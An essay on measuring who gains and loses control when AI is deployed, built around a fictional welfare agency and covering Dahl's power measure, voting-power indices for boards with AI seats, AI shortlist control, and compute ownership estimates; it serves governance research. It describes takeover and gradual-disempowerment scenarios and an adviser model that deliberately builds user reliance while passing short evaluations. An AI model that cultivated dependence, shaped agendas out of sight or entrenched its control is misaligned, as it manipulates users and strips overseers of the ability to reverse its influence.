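# Measuring who gains and who loses control through AI deployment

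## Control, power and what a measure of them must show

When an organization puts an AI system to work, it often gives some people more say over decisions and others less. Political scientists, economists, philosophers and AI governance researchers have proposed many ways to measure such shifts, from counts of overturned decisions to shares of the world's AI chips. Some of these researchers worry about people whom automated systems treat unjustly today, while others fear a future in which a few actors, or no humans at all, control nearly everything that matters.

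A welfare agency automates its decisions on disability benefit. This example is fictional, but real automated benefit systems have ended in scandal. Until last year, a caseworker read each file, called the applicant if something looked odd, and decided. Now software from a private vendor scores every application. Applications with high scores go straight to payment, while the rest go to a caseworker with a recommendation to refuse, and the caseworker has six minutes per file.

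The applicant has lost the chance to persuade someone with discretion. The caseworker has lost most of that discretion but still signs the letters. The agency's managers can now change the treatment of every applicant in the country by moving one threshold, without persuading several hundred caseworkers. But they cannot rewrite the scoring model, and after a few years leaving the vendor may be very expensive. The vendor has gained some control over benefit policy, possibly without wanting it. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) locates power in the choice of who classifies people and who picks the objective function, the quantity that a system's builders set it to maximize. Parliament wrote this agency's eligibility rules, but an engineer at the vendor decided how many wrongful refusals to accept for each fraudulent claim the software catches.

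So the agency gained control over its staff and lost some to its supplier. A single figure for "the agency's power" would not show either change.

### From an intuition to a subtraction

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power*). *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, adapts this for AI and defines power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favors, including over the resistance of others. Control is power over a particular decision, system or resource.

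In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A gets B to do something that B would not otherwise do. One can at least imagine measuring power defined this way, but most of the difficulty lies in establishing what B would otherwise have done. Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and commanding all drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but he has no power over them because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who diverts traffic from its usual course does have power over the drivers.

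Dahl then made the comparison a subtraction. Let p₁ be the probability that B does some particular thing when A acts, and p₂ the probability that B does it when A does not act. The amount of A's power is

M = p₁ − p₂

Suppose the US Senate votes for a tax increase with probability 0.4 if the president appeals for one on television, and with probability 0.1 if the president stays silent. M is the difference, 0.3. If the two probabilities are equal, M is zero and the president has no power by this means. M is negative when a request makes the outcome less likely. If a father's every request for help with the lawn sends his son off to swim, the father has power over his son, but it is of little use to him.

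The same calculation works for the caseworker, here with made-up numbers. Before the software arrived, among applicants with similar files, the probability of getting the benefit was 0.9 for those the caseworker favored and 0.2 for the others, so M was 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Under the new system, the caseworker still signs every letter but needs a supervisor's approval to go against the software. The probabilities become 0.5 and 0.4, and M falls to 0.1.

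Nobody observes both probabilities for the same file. Dahl ran into this problem when he and two colleagues ranked 34 senators by their influence between 1946 and 1954. They needed records of what each senator did before a vote, but none existed, so they inferred it from the votes themselves. Dahl saw that this created what he called the problem of the chameleon. A senator who takes no position in advance and votes with whichever side looks likely to win would rank near the top. The same problem arises when a caseworker accepts 98 percent of the software's recommendations. The vendor may have built software that matches the caseworker's judgment very well, or the caseworker may have stopped exercising any judgment.

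Dahl also doubted that anyone could put all power on one scale. He could get ten students to an examination on a Friday afternoon almost without fail, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the parking limit. Dahl thought any ranking of the two by power would be arbitrary, because no valid method combines the range of behavior affected, the number of people and the change in probability. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) separates similar dimensions for AI, namely the degree of power over a person, its scope across that person's life, and its concentration, meaning how many people one actor has power over. An actor can rank very low on one dimension and very high on another. Someone who can shift each voter's opinion by a fraction of a percent has almost no power over any one voter, but may still decide the election in an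 evenly divided country.

This is a problem for composite scores such as the AI Power Disparity Index, because someone must choose weights for things that have no common unit. It is less of a problem when comparing like with like. Comparing one agency before and after automation, with the same kind of applicant and decision, is close to the best case for Dahl's method.

### What a record of decisions leaves out

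M applies to decisions that somebody makes. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) objected that researchers who look only at decisions miss what they called nondecision-making, in which powerful people confine decisions to "safe" issues so that questions that would hurt them never come up. In the welfare agency, the complaint form might have boxes for "wrong address" and "wrong income" but none for "the scoring model is wrong". An auditor who counted the complaints would find none about the model and conclude that it worked well.

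Power over what people want or believe is even harder to observe. Lazar lists it as one of the ways people use AI to exercise power, along with directly affecting someone's prospects and changing the options open to them. For example, some disabled people may hear that others were refused, come to believe that people like them do not qualify, and never apply. The agency then records no refusals or appeals from them, and its approval rate may even rise.

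A researcher can partly address this, for instance by surveying people who qualify but have not claimed. But few complaints may reflect either satisfaction or resignation, and a researcher who treats contentment as evidence of domination will find domination whether or not it exists. A finding of domination therefore needs independent support, such as evidence that people change their minds once they learn the rules.

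### Abilities, resources and results

So far, "power" has meant power over others. People also have power to do things, and AI clearly adds to it. Lazar points out that language models could greatly empower people who cannot afford professional expertise. An applicant who uses a chatbot to write a clear, well-argued appeal can now do something that used to require paying a lawyer. But if the agency ignores the appeal, it has as much power over the applicant as before. Lazar treats the spread of new abilities mainly as a question of fair distribution, and thinks that power over others raises separate moral problems. The distinction matters for measurement because the number of people who use AI is the easiest thing to count, and it is at best evidence about power to do things.

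Holding a resource also differs from getting results with it. Dahl described the resources behind an actor's power as inert. A president can veto bills and hand out judgeships, but these don't influence a senator until the president uses them to make a promise or a threat. Bachrach and Baratz suggested that the United States confused the two when it armed Chiang Kai-shek's government in the Chinese civil war and "mistook the instruments of power for power itself". The philosopher Peter Morriss calls this mistake the vehicle fallacy. Keith Dowding replied that inferring power from resources is not a fallacy if one measures the resources relative to what others hold. That seems right, and it is a reason to measure shares rather than totals. Ten thousand AI chips give a company a strong position if its rivals have a hundred each, but a very weak one if they have a million each. Even a share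 is only evidence of what its holder could do, and whoever measures control still has to show that the holder can turn it into outcomes.

Losses and gains need not balance either. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition of control than the one above, namely the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can lose control without any AI system, or anyone else, gaining it. If a fault in the vendor's software refuses applicants more or less at random, the applicants lose control, the agency loses control over its own policy, and nobody gains any. A researcher who looked only for gains would miss these losses. Control in this account is also always relative to who holds it and at what level. The agency may not know why the software refused any given applicant and still have full control of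 its total budget.

### Who is worse off now

Much research on algorithmic fairness compares error rates between groups. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) argues that this kind of formal analysis cannot account for social hierarchy because it covers only isolated decision points. The welfare agency could equalize its rates of wrongful refusal across ethnic groups, and so pass every such comparison, while still leaving all of its applicants with nobody to dispute a decision with.

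The AI researcher Pratyusha Kalluri titled a short 2020 article "Don't ask if artificial intelligence is good or fair, ask how it shifts power". *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022) recounts Kalluri's argument that ethical work on AI is genuine when it brings concrete material change for the most marginalized people and moves power from the most powerful to the least. Answering Kalluri's question requires finding out whether control moved toward the agency or toward the applicant, which an error rate can't show because it describes only the software's output.

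*The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) still draws on the maxim, advising product managers to think about imbalances of power instead of bias. It recommends this partly because "bias" has so many mathematical definitions that engineers find it ambiguous or unworkable. Power has about as many definitions and far fewer established measurements, so the change helps engineers only if somebody can specify what to measure.

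A shift of power toward an institution also does not prove an injustice. Lazar notes that power is everywhere and is not necessarily bad. If the agency's software also exposed landlords who filed false claims in their tenants' names, the agency would gain power over the landlords, and few people would object. A measure can give the direction and size of a shift, but judging whether the shift is legitimate requires an argument about rights and accountability.

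### Whether anyone could take control back

The second worry is about scale and permanence. Stead and Hobbs define extreme power concentration as a scenario in which AI lets one actor or a small group gain enough power to severely disempower most people, in a way that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. Their definition has three parts, and all three have to hold:

1. AI enables an actor to acquire power, for instance through better models, more chips, or a position that lets it get more out of the same technology.
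2. The actor uses that power to disempower a majority of people, whether politically, economically, by force or by controlling what they know.
3. The disempowerment becomes structurally entrenched.

Ordinary monopolies and dictatorships do not automatically meet the third condition. Heads of state have always needed generals and senior officials, and company heads have needed boards and executives, any of whom might turn on them. Ordinary people have had some leverage because someone had to do the work, fight the wars and enforce the laws. Stead and Hobbs worry that loyal AI systems could end this dependence on other people. Chip counts bear only on the first condition. The third is the hardest to detect early, because the clearest proof that an arrangement cannot be reversed is a failed attempt to reverse it.

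*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how a similar end point could be reached without anyone seizing power. Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. The paper argues that these systems now serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also cannot run without people, so those in charge have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. We tend to overlook the second reason because we have never lived without it. Both reasons weaken as AI takes over labor and thinking. Firms that keep humans involved lose to firms that do not, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want.

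Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies and sharing out the proceeds would only move the problem, because citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Their best real-world evidence is the rentier state, whose government lives on oil or similar income and so needs less from its people. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions already in place can survive, although Norway still needed its people to run the country.

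Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks toward zero, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Familiar statistics can be misleading in the relative case, since output and household consumption could both look excellent throughout. Measures of concentration could fail as well. If thousands of competing firms each hand their decisions to AI systems, no small group ends up in control, and an index of market shares might not change at all.

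*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives a reason to think the two worries may overlap. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt large-scale event wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor. In a thought experiment set in 2040, manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance and lost jobs are each survivable alone, but they combine, and the damage spreads between the economy, politics and the military.

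If something like the accumulative hypothesis is true, some of the harms that concern Kalluri are early stages of the catastrophe that concerns others, and one variable could track both. An example is the chance that a person wronged by an automated system can get the decision changed. A fall in one welfare agency is an injustice to its applicants now, but if the chance falls over the same decade in banks, courts, tax offices and workplaces, a society is losing its ability to notice and correct mistakes. A thought experiment does not show that this path is likely, and Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds lie. The decisive hypothesis is also a reason not to rely on slow statistics. A small group could take control of a very capable system in a week, and an annual table of appeals would show nothing unusual until its next edition.

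### Four questions to ask of any measure

Researchers cannot observe control directly, so they rely on indicators, which are observable quantities that serve as signs of it. Four questions help to identify which indicators are useful.

**Does it register a loss of control, or only the use of AI?** A caseworker who drafts letters with a chatbot and one who approves an AI's refusals without review both count as users. Kulveit and colleagues list distinguishing helpful augmentation from displaced influence as an open research problem. Dahl's subtraction at least provides a criterion, which is whether the outcome would have been different if the person had acted differently.

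A measure of control must show who loses it. An average across all applicants can improve while disabled people with unusual conditions lose every way to reach a human. Researchers studying injustice need results broken down by group, and those studying extreme concentration of power also need to know whether most people lose control and who gains it.

**Does the measure move before the change is hard to reverse?** Discovering problems with the software is of little use once the agency has dismissed its experienced caseworkers and can no longer assess a claim without the vendor. A fall in the number of staff who can assess claims by hand would have been an earlier sign.

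Outsiders should be able to check a measure of control, because those who gain control through an AI deployment often hold the data on it and have an incentive to publish the measures on which they do well. When an agency uses a vendor's system, for example, the vendor holds the logs and the agency decides which figures to publish. An applicant's lawyer, a journalist or a rival ministry should be able to get the underlying records and arrive at the same number.

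## Formal models of who decides

Dahl's subtraction covers one actor and one decision, but much of what happens to a welfare agency's applicants depends on groups, such as the board that sets policy or the committee that approves the budget. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), published by the American policy institute RAND, models how people in such groups lose the capacity to shape collective outcomes. It adds AI systems to the groups described by social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) applies the same theory to the reverse problem of how a society can control AI.

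### Decisive coalitions

A coalition is decisive for a choice if its members can settle the matter whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if it loses this ability when any member leaves. Suppose a board of five people sets an agency's policy by majority vote. Any three members form a minimal decisive coalition. Any four are also decisive, but not minimal, because one could leave and the other three would still win. There are ten ways to pick three people from five, so the board has ten minimal decisive coalitions.

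Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones and their composition. On this board the distribution is even, since each member belongs to six of the ten minimal coalitions. Each minimal coalition consists of three humans.

AI can change these numbers in three ways, which Moon and Boudreaux call pathways:

- **Human disenfranchisement:** fewer humans hold decision-making roles. The board might shrink from five members to three because software has taken over part of its work.
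- **AI enfranchisement:** AI systems gain decision-making power themselves. They do not need a formal seat for this. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with Boudreaux, also covers AI systems that become members of a deciding group in effect.
- **AI agenda control:** humans keep their votes, but AI systems shape which alternatives reach them.

The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Moon and Boudreaux want institutions to monitor how far they are from that state.

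### An AI bloc on a board of five

Two board members retire, and the agency gives their seats to two AI systems. Both run the vendor's model on the same papers, so they always vote together. A majority still takes three votes. The three humans can win by voting together, while the two AI systems need only one human to join them. This reduces the number of minimal winning coalitions from ten to four.

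In this example, the size of a minimal coalition depends on whether the bloc counts as one member or two. If it counts as one, three of the four coalitions have two members instead of three; otherwise, all four have three. An observer who didn't know that the two systems always agree would still list ten coalitions, because no one can identify a bloc from the seating plan and the voting rule alone.

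The Banzhaf index measures a member's share of power by counting the ways the other members could vote in which this member's vote changes the result, then dividing by the total of such cases for all members. The three humans can vote in eight ways, and the bloc changes the result in six of them, all except the two in which the humans are unanimous. A human's vote changes the result in only two cases out of eight, when the bloc's two votes oppose those of both other humans. The total is 6 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 12. The bloc therefore has 6/12, or half of the power, with 40 percent of the seats, and each human has 2/12, or one sixth.

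Before the division, the index equals Dahl's M, assuming everyone else votes by tossing a coin. A motion passes with probability 7/8 if the bloc supports it and 1/8 if the bloc opposes it, so the bloc's M is 7/8 − 1/8 = 0.75. Each human's M is 0.25, down from 0.375 on the all-human board.

The same calculation works for any number of AI seats:

| Seats held by the AI bloc | Minimal decisive coalitions | Entirely human ones | Fewest humans needed to win | Bloc's share of power | Each human's share |
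|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 3 | none | 20% |
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 17% |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

The bloc gains 20 points of power from its first seat, 30 from its second and 50 from its third. Moon and Boudreaux say their metrics can help detect this kind of nonlinear acceleration. The last row also shows that someone can keep a seat and a vote but have no power. John Banzhaf, the lawyer the index is named after, complained of this in 1965 on a county board in New York. As Banzhaf understood its rules, three of the six members held 5 of the 30 votes between them and could never change a result.

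The model's weak point is its assumption that the humans vote independently, as if by coin toss. If two of the three humans always agree, they form a bloc. Any two of the three remaining parties can then win together, and the AI bloc's share of power falls from a half to a third. If all three humans always agree, the AI bloc has no power. Its share therefore depends on the humans disagreeing, and a researcher who wants a realistic figure has to find out how often they disagree and about what.

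Converting each voter's probability of deciding the result into a share of the total can hide a bloc's influence in a larger body. Suppose 10 of the 101 members of an assembly are copies of one model that vote together, and the other 91 vote independently, each equally likely to vote yes or no. The bloc's share of power is about 14 percent, only modestly above its 10 percent of the seats. But it decides the result about 70 percent of the time, because the other 91 votes usually split close to evenly. Each human decides the result about 5 percent of the time. The undivided probability is therefore more useful to anyone worried about many copies of one model.

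### When the board can no longer reverse course

With two AI seats on the board, the three humans can still vote to take the seats back, but only if all three agree. The danger comes with the third AI seat, because the humans then need the bloc's own votes to remove it. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (Gafni, 2025) studies this situation in general. In its model, members use their existing voting rule to decide whether to replace that rule, and a rule is self-maintaining if no alternative can ever win such a vote.

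Voting rules are only part of what makes a loss of control permanent. Boudreaux says in the RAND interview that people may also no longer have the skills to take decisions back, and that removing AI from many structures at once would be costly and complex. A list of coalitions shows neither obstacle. For example, a board could have an all-human majority and still be unable to run the agency without the vendor.

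Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions in high-stakes fields such as the military and critical infrastructure. On the board with two AI seats, the agency could require every winning majority to include at least two humans. This would reduce the AI bloc's share of power from 50 percent to 25 percent, the same as each human's. The rule works only if the humans decide for themselves how to vote.

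Requiring human presence protects much less against extreme power concentration. If the agency's director gains sole authority and runs everything with obedient AI systems, the only minimal coalition is the director, and its composition is 100 percent human. The number of coalitions can mislead in the opposite direction. Under a unanimity rule, the only decisive coalition is the whole board, so a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. This fits the wording of the end state, although every member has a veto. Analysts need to read the three metrics together and record which humans are in the coalitions as well as how many.

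### When the AI writes the shortlist

In the next case, humans hold all five seats again, and the board has to choose one of 100 possible designs for the disability benefit. Nobody can read 100 designs, so an AI system picks three and the board votes on those.

None of the three metrics changes for this vote. There are still ten minimal coalitions of three humans each, and every member still has a fifth of the power. Yet whoever controls the shortlist may control the outcome almost entirely. Suppose all five members would rank the 100 designs in the same order if they read them. The AI system could then get any of the top 98 designs chosen unanimously by listing it with two worse ones, and the minutes would show a board in full agreement.

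Applying the model to all 100 designs gives a different result. For the 97 that the AI system left out, no group of humans is decisive, not even all five together, because only a coalition that includes the AI system could get one adopted. In that sense the model covers agenda control, but the calculation requires knowing which designs existed and who could have put them before the board. Boudreaux calls agenda control "practically invisible" because people do not know about options that the AI has excluded. Bachrach and Baratz had the same difficulty with issues that powerful people kept off the agenda. Researchers studying AI systems have an advantage, because software can keep a record of everything it rejected.

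An auditor with access to that record could add a few rejected options to the shortlist in a random half of the board's decisions. If the board almost never chooses them, the shortlist is probably saving time without excluding many options the board would choose. If the board chooses them in a third of cases, the AI system has been determining many of the outcomes. The board also needs the right to call for more options. If three members can demand the full list, they have a legal way around the AI system, but they will rarely use it if every shortlist looks reasonable.

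### Whose welfare the decisions favor

Coalitions show who can settle a decision. Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, begin from the decisions themselves. In their setup, an employer, court or school chooses people so as to maximize the average of

W × (M − c)

W is 1 for a person who is chosen and 0 for everyone else. M is what Kasy and Abebe call merit, meaning whatever the decision-maker cares about, such as a worker's productivity. c is the cost of choosing someone, such as the wage.

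A common test of fairness is whether the people chosen from each group have the same average merit. Kasy and Abebe show that an employer who cares only about profit always passes if merit is a yes-or-no matter and the employer can predict it perfectly. The test treats the employer's goal as given, so they propose asking who gets to pick the goal, and they formalize one possible notion of power through "inverse welfare weights". A welfare weight is the value that a decision-maker places on one more unit of benefit for a particular person. Economists normally assume these weights and work out the best decisions, but Kasy and Abebe start with the actual decisions and work out which weights would make them the best ones.

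Two groups are enough to show how this works. The welfare agency has a limited number of places in a home-care program, and its software ranks applicants from the city and the countryside. Near the cutoff, a place would give a city applicant 10 more hours of independent life a week and a rural applicant 20. If the agency valued everyone's hours equally, it would move places from the city to the countryside until the two gains were equal. If it is content with the present ranking, the weights w must satisfy

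w(city) × 10 = w(rural) × 20

The weight on a city applicant is therefore twice the weight on a rural one. Nobody at the agency needs to have intended this. An engineer may have trained the software on past use of home care, which was lower in the countryside because fewer carers work there.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, applied this kind of reasoning to PROGRESA, a large anti-poverty program in Mexico. They used machine learning to estimate how much each household gained in consumption, child health and school attendance, then searched for the weights that best explained the order in which the program ranked households. Indigenous households were more likely to get the program, but they also gained so much more from it that the ranking was consistent with valuing them 11.7 percent less than other households. Counting only places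 would have wrongly suggested that the program favored them. The estimated weights were also 5.7 percent higher for each extra person in a household and 32.8 percent lower for households whose head had a high school education.

The method needs data on how a program affects all types of households, including those it would normally exclude. Björkegren and colleagues had this data from a randomized trial, but few agencies test their benefits on people they intend to refuse. The analyst also has to choose which outcomes and characteristics to include, and a bad choice can hide a bias. If officials favor one ethnic group and the analyst leaves ethnicity out, the result may look like a preference for people with a certain income. The recovered weights are consistent with the decisions, but they may not be weights that anyone held.

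*Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2019) translates the error that a classifier minimizes into implied weights on individuals and groups. It also shows that requiring stricter parity between two groups can leave both worse off, so satisfying a fairness rule may not help the people it is meant to protect.

Welfare weights are a good tool for finding present injustice, but they measure whose interests a decision serves, which can differ greatly from who controls it. Parents may give a small child's welfare enormous weight and the child almost no say. An AI-run state could likewise give all its citizens equal and generous weight while none of them could change anything, and its inverse welfare weights would look excellent. This is a serious gap when the concern is gradual disempowerment. Weights are better evidence about control when they shift. If the weight on rural applicants falls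 sharply after a new vendor arrives, one party's preferences have displaced another's, and an investigator can find out whose.

### Power as the ability to reach many goals

Another family of models measures what a person or machine could achieve from its current position, without reference to voting. Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a well-known version in 2021 called POWER, which is roughly how well an actor could do on average across many possible goals. They used it to argue that a capable AI system would tend to seek power, because having more options helps with most goals.

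Because we do not know what the actor wants, we can treat each available outcome as having a value drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. With one outcome available, the actor can expect 0.5. With three, the best is worth 0.75 on average, and with n it is worth n/(n + 1). Someone choosing alone from 100 benefit designs could therefore expect 0.99. If an AI system first cuts these to three without regard to what the person wants, the expected value falls to 0.75. POWER therefore falls under agenda control even though the person has the same vote, but measuring the fall requires knowing what the original options were.

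The problem with this measure is that it draws goals at random. Oberman (2026) notes in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* that critics of Turner's theorems think the results depend mostly on the assumed distribution of goals. Suppose the agency refuses an applicant's benefit and offers nine training courses instead. The applicant now has nine options instead of one, so their measured power under random goals rises from 0.5 to 0.9. But an applicant who needs money for rent has gained no useful power. Averaging over many goals may be the best one can do for a future AI system whose goals nobody knows, but with applicants it makes more sense to ask what they want.

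### Power lost through advice

Oberman instead asks what a person with particular goals can still guarantee. The model describes an AI adviser that can only talk. On each occasion the person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. This reliance changes over time:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the adviser's message builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. Oberman gives the example of driving directions. They are usually right, so the driver stops checking them and a year later could not find the way alone.

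The person's power is the best result they can guarantee with their own plan, whatever the adviser says. In Oberman's smallest example, someone who acts alone always does a hard but worthwhile task, while bad advice would steer them to an easy substitute. If ε is 0.3, they can guarantee doing the worthwhile task only 70 percent of the time, so their loss of power is exactly ε.

An adviser trained to win approval may have a reason to raise ε, because people who already defer to it rate the same answer more highly. In the example, a message that builds reliance lowers the adviser's approval by 0.1 units now and raises it by 0.01 in every later round. The adviser discounts each round by 5 percent relative to the one before. If the first message of a 15-round conversation builds reliance, the discounted later gains total about 0.097, slightly less than the initial loss. Over 16 rounds they total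 about 0.102. The adviser therefore does best to build no reliance in 15-round sessions and to start building it in 16-round sessions. If the relationship has no end and reliance does not fade, the adviser does best, with the same numbers, to keep building reliance for 64 rounds, until the person follows it nearly half the time.

The particular numbers are arbitrary, but the example matters for measurement because an evaluator who tests the adviser on launch day, or in short sessions, would find nothing wrong with it. Oberman proves that no check of ε at launch can rule out a near-total loss later unless it takes into account how long the relationship will last. Evaluators have to measure reliance repeatedly in the same people. Oberman also compares two safeguards. An outside limit on ε bounds what the person can lose from that point on, and wiping the adviser's influence often enough removes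 the incentive to build reliance. Neither restores what the person has already lost by following bad advice.

Oberman's measure assumes the worst about the adviser, so a person who follows excellent advice still loses power because the adviser could have exploited them. Oberman counts the benefit of good advice separately, as a gain. This is a defensible view of freedom, but it means that greater reliance alone does not show that anyone is worse off. The model also leaves out people who use advice to form a better plan of their own, which is surely a large part of how people use AI, and the decay of unused skills, which would increase the loss of power.

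### What the models need from outside

All of these calculations start from a list of decisions that someone has drawn up. The welfare agency might make 100,000 decisions on individual claims in a year and one decision about the threshold that governs them. If caseworkers sign all the claims and the vendor's software sets the threshold, humans made 99.999 percent of the decisions. That figure is correct but nearly useless as a measure of control. Weighting each decision by the number of people it affects would make the threshold count for half of the total. Weighting by money, or by how hard a mistake is to undo, would give other answers. Social choice theory has no preferred set of weights, so whoever picks them can make the same agency look human-run or automated.

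Data on real coalitions are also scarce. Rules of procedure show who may vote, but not who votes together or who follows whose advice. If two of five human board members always vote as the same AI system recommends, the board has the same four minimal coalitions as one where the AI system holds two of the five seats, and the AI system has half of the power without holding a seat. Years of unanimous votes would not reveal this either. To find out, a researcher would have to compare the members' votes with the recommendations they received, and ideally vary the recommendations. For practical monitoring, Boudreaux suggests three trends that are easier to track: how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI system's authority is.

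RAND is developing what Boudreaux calls agency audits, which governments, companies and researchers could use to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making, much as they already test whether a model helps with cyberattacks. A related test for individuals, *HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), evaluates how far AI assistants support the agency of the people who use them. But an assistant could do this perfectly in conversation and still hold half of the voting power on a board of five if it and a copy of itself filled two of the seats. An agency audit has to specify the institution, the voting rule and the model's place in the process, because the same model may draft letters in one office and choose the shortlist in another.

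Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that organizations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. Of their proposals, this is the easiest to try without a theory of coalitions. The welfare agency could switch off the software for a week, give its caseworkers a random sample of claims, and see how many they decide correctly. If it repeated the test every year, a falling score would be an early warning that human decision-making was becoming harder to restore. An outside body could check the score by marking the same files.

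## Shares of computing power and access to the strongest models

Few boards keep the records an analyst would need to identify their real coalitions. AI chips are easier to count because a handful of companies design nearly all of them, and most of those companies publish their revenue. The chips supply compute, the computing capacity developers use to train and run AI models. Compute is an inert resource in Dahl's sense, but training a leading model, or running a million copies of one, requires a great deal of it, so its distribution at least narrows down who could become very powerful through AI.

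### Estimating who owns the chips

The research institute Epoch AI publishes estimates of who owns the world's AI chips. To add up different chips, it converts them to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

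The calculation begins with sales. Dividing a chip designer's revenue by its average price gives a rough number of chips, and the harder part is working out who received them. For Nvidia, whose chips provide most of the world's AI compute, Epoch AI proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Nvidia tells investors what share of its data center revenue comes from its largest cloud customers. The answer is usually about half.
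2. Financial analysts estimate how much each customer bought. Their figures through 2024 give Microsoft about 21 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue and Meta about 11 percent.
3. Epoch AI checks these shares against what the customers spend on buildings and equipment. If Meta's share had stayed at 11 percent in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a falling part of Meta's capital spending in the middle of an AI building boom. That seemed wrong, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13 percent.
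4. The biggest buyers pay less per chip. If half of all sales go to customers with a 10 percent discount, the average price is 95 percent of the full price and theirs is 90 percent. They therefore get about 6 percent more chips than their spending suggests.

Epoch AI credits Google and Amazon with the chips they design for themselves. It then runs the calculation many times, with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, and reports the median and the range containing the middle 90 percent of results.

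By this method, Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the compute it tracks at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world total. The trend may be slowing, since Nvidia said other customers led its growth in the quarter ending January 2026.

Smuggling makes estimates of who owns the chips less reliable. Epoch AI estimates that 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of US export controls. Its median estimate for everything Nvidia has officially sold there since 2022 is only 400,000. Roughly a quarter of Nvidia's compute also belongs to smaller owners that have not been fully broken down. These gaps have little effect on the finding that five companies hold most of the chips, but they would matter a lot to someone looking for a hidden stockpile.

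### Who uses them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025, whoever owned it:

| Developer | Median, in millions of H100-equivalents | 90 percent range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.743 | 1.251–2.185 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.583 | 1.008–2.549 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.190 | 0.842–1.717 | 19% |
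| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.996 | 0.606–1.638 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.615 | 0.551–0.700 | 10% |

OpenAI is near the top of this list but hardly appears among the owners because it rents nearly all its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and other cloud companies. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. Google and Meta own enormous amounts of computing power, but their AI labs get only part of it, and the rest goes to cloud customers or to the systems that choose advertisements and posts.

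The five estimates vary in reliability. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers drew 1.9 gigawatts, and Epoch AI converted that into chips. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives almost the same result, 1.64 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) acknowledges that the Google DeepMind figure needs much more guesswork. Google had about 3.42 million H100-equivalents in operation, and its finance chief said that about half of its AI compute served Google Cloud. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work took 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the other half. That averages 46 percent, or 1.58 million, but the true share could be anywhere from a third to two thirds. The Anthropic figure relies mainly on a leaked memo to investors in which OpenAI, a rival, estimated Anthropic's capacity. Outsiders can't check inputs like these, although they can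 rerun Epoch AI's published code.

Owners and renters control different things. While a contract lasts, OpenAI decides whether the chips it rents from Microsoft train a new model or answer customers' questions. Microsoft decides whether to renew the contract, at what price, and whether to build more. It could presumably also switch the machines off and face a lawsuit. Figures on use are needed to tell which company could put a million AI systems to work tomorrow, but figures on ownership are a better guide to who could stop it.

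Ownership and use of computing power can also change separately. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes how Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI. The contract, which also covers part of a second site, costs up to $15 billion a year. It transferred the use of compute equal to about 5 percent of the five developers' December total from xAI to Anthropic, but a table of owners would not show the change.

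Even counting compute by who uses it is ambiguous. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on machines that OpenAI may be unable to redirect to research. Including these machines could increase OpenAI's compute total by as much as a quarter. They help spread OpenAI's technology, but give OpenAI less control than chips it can assign as it likes.

### One index, several answers

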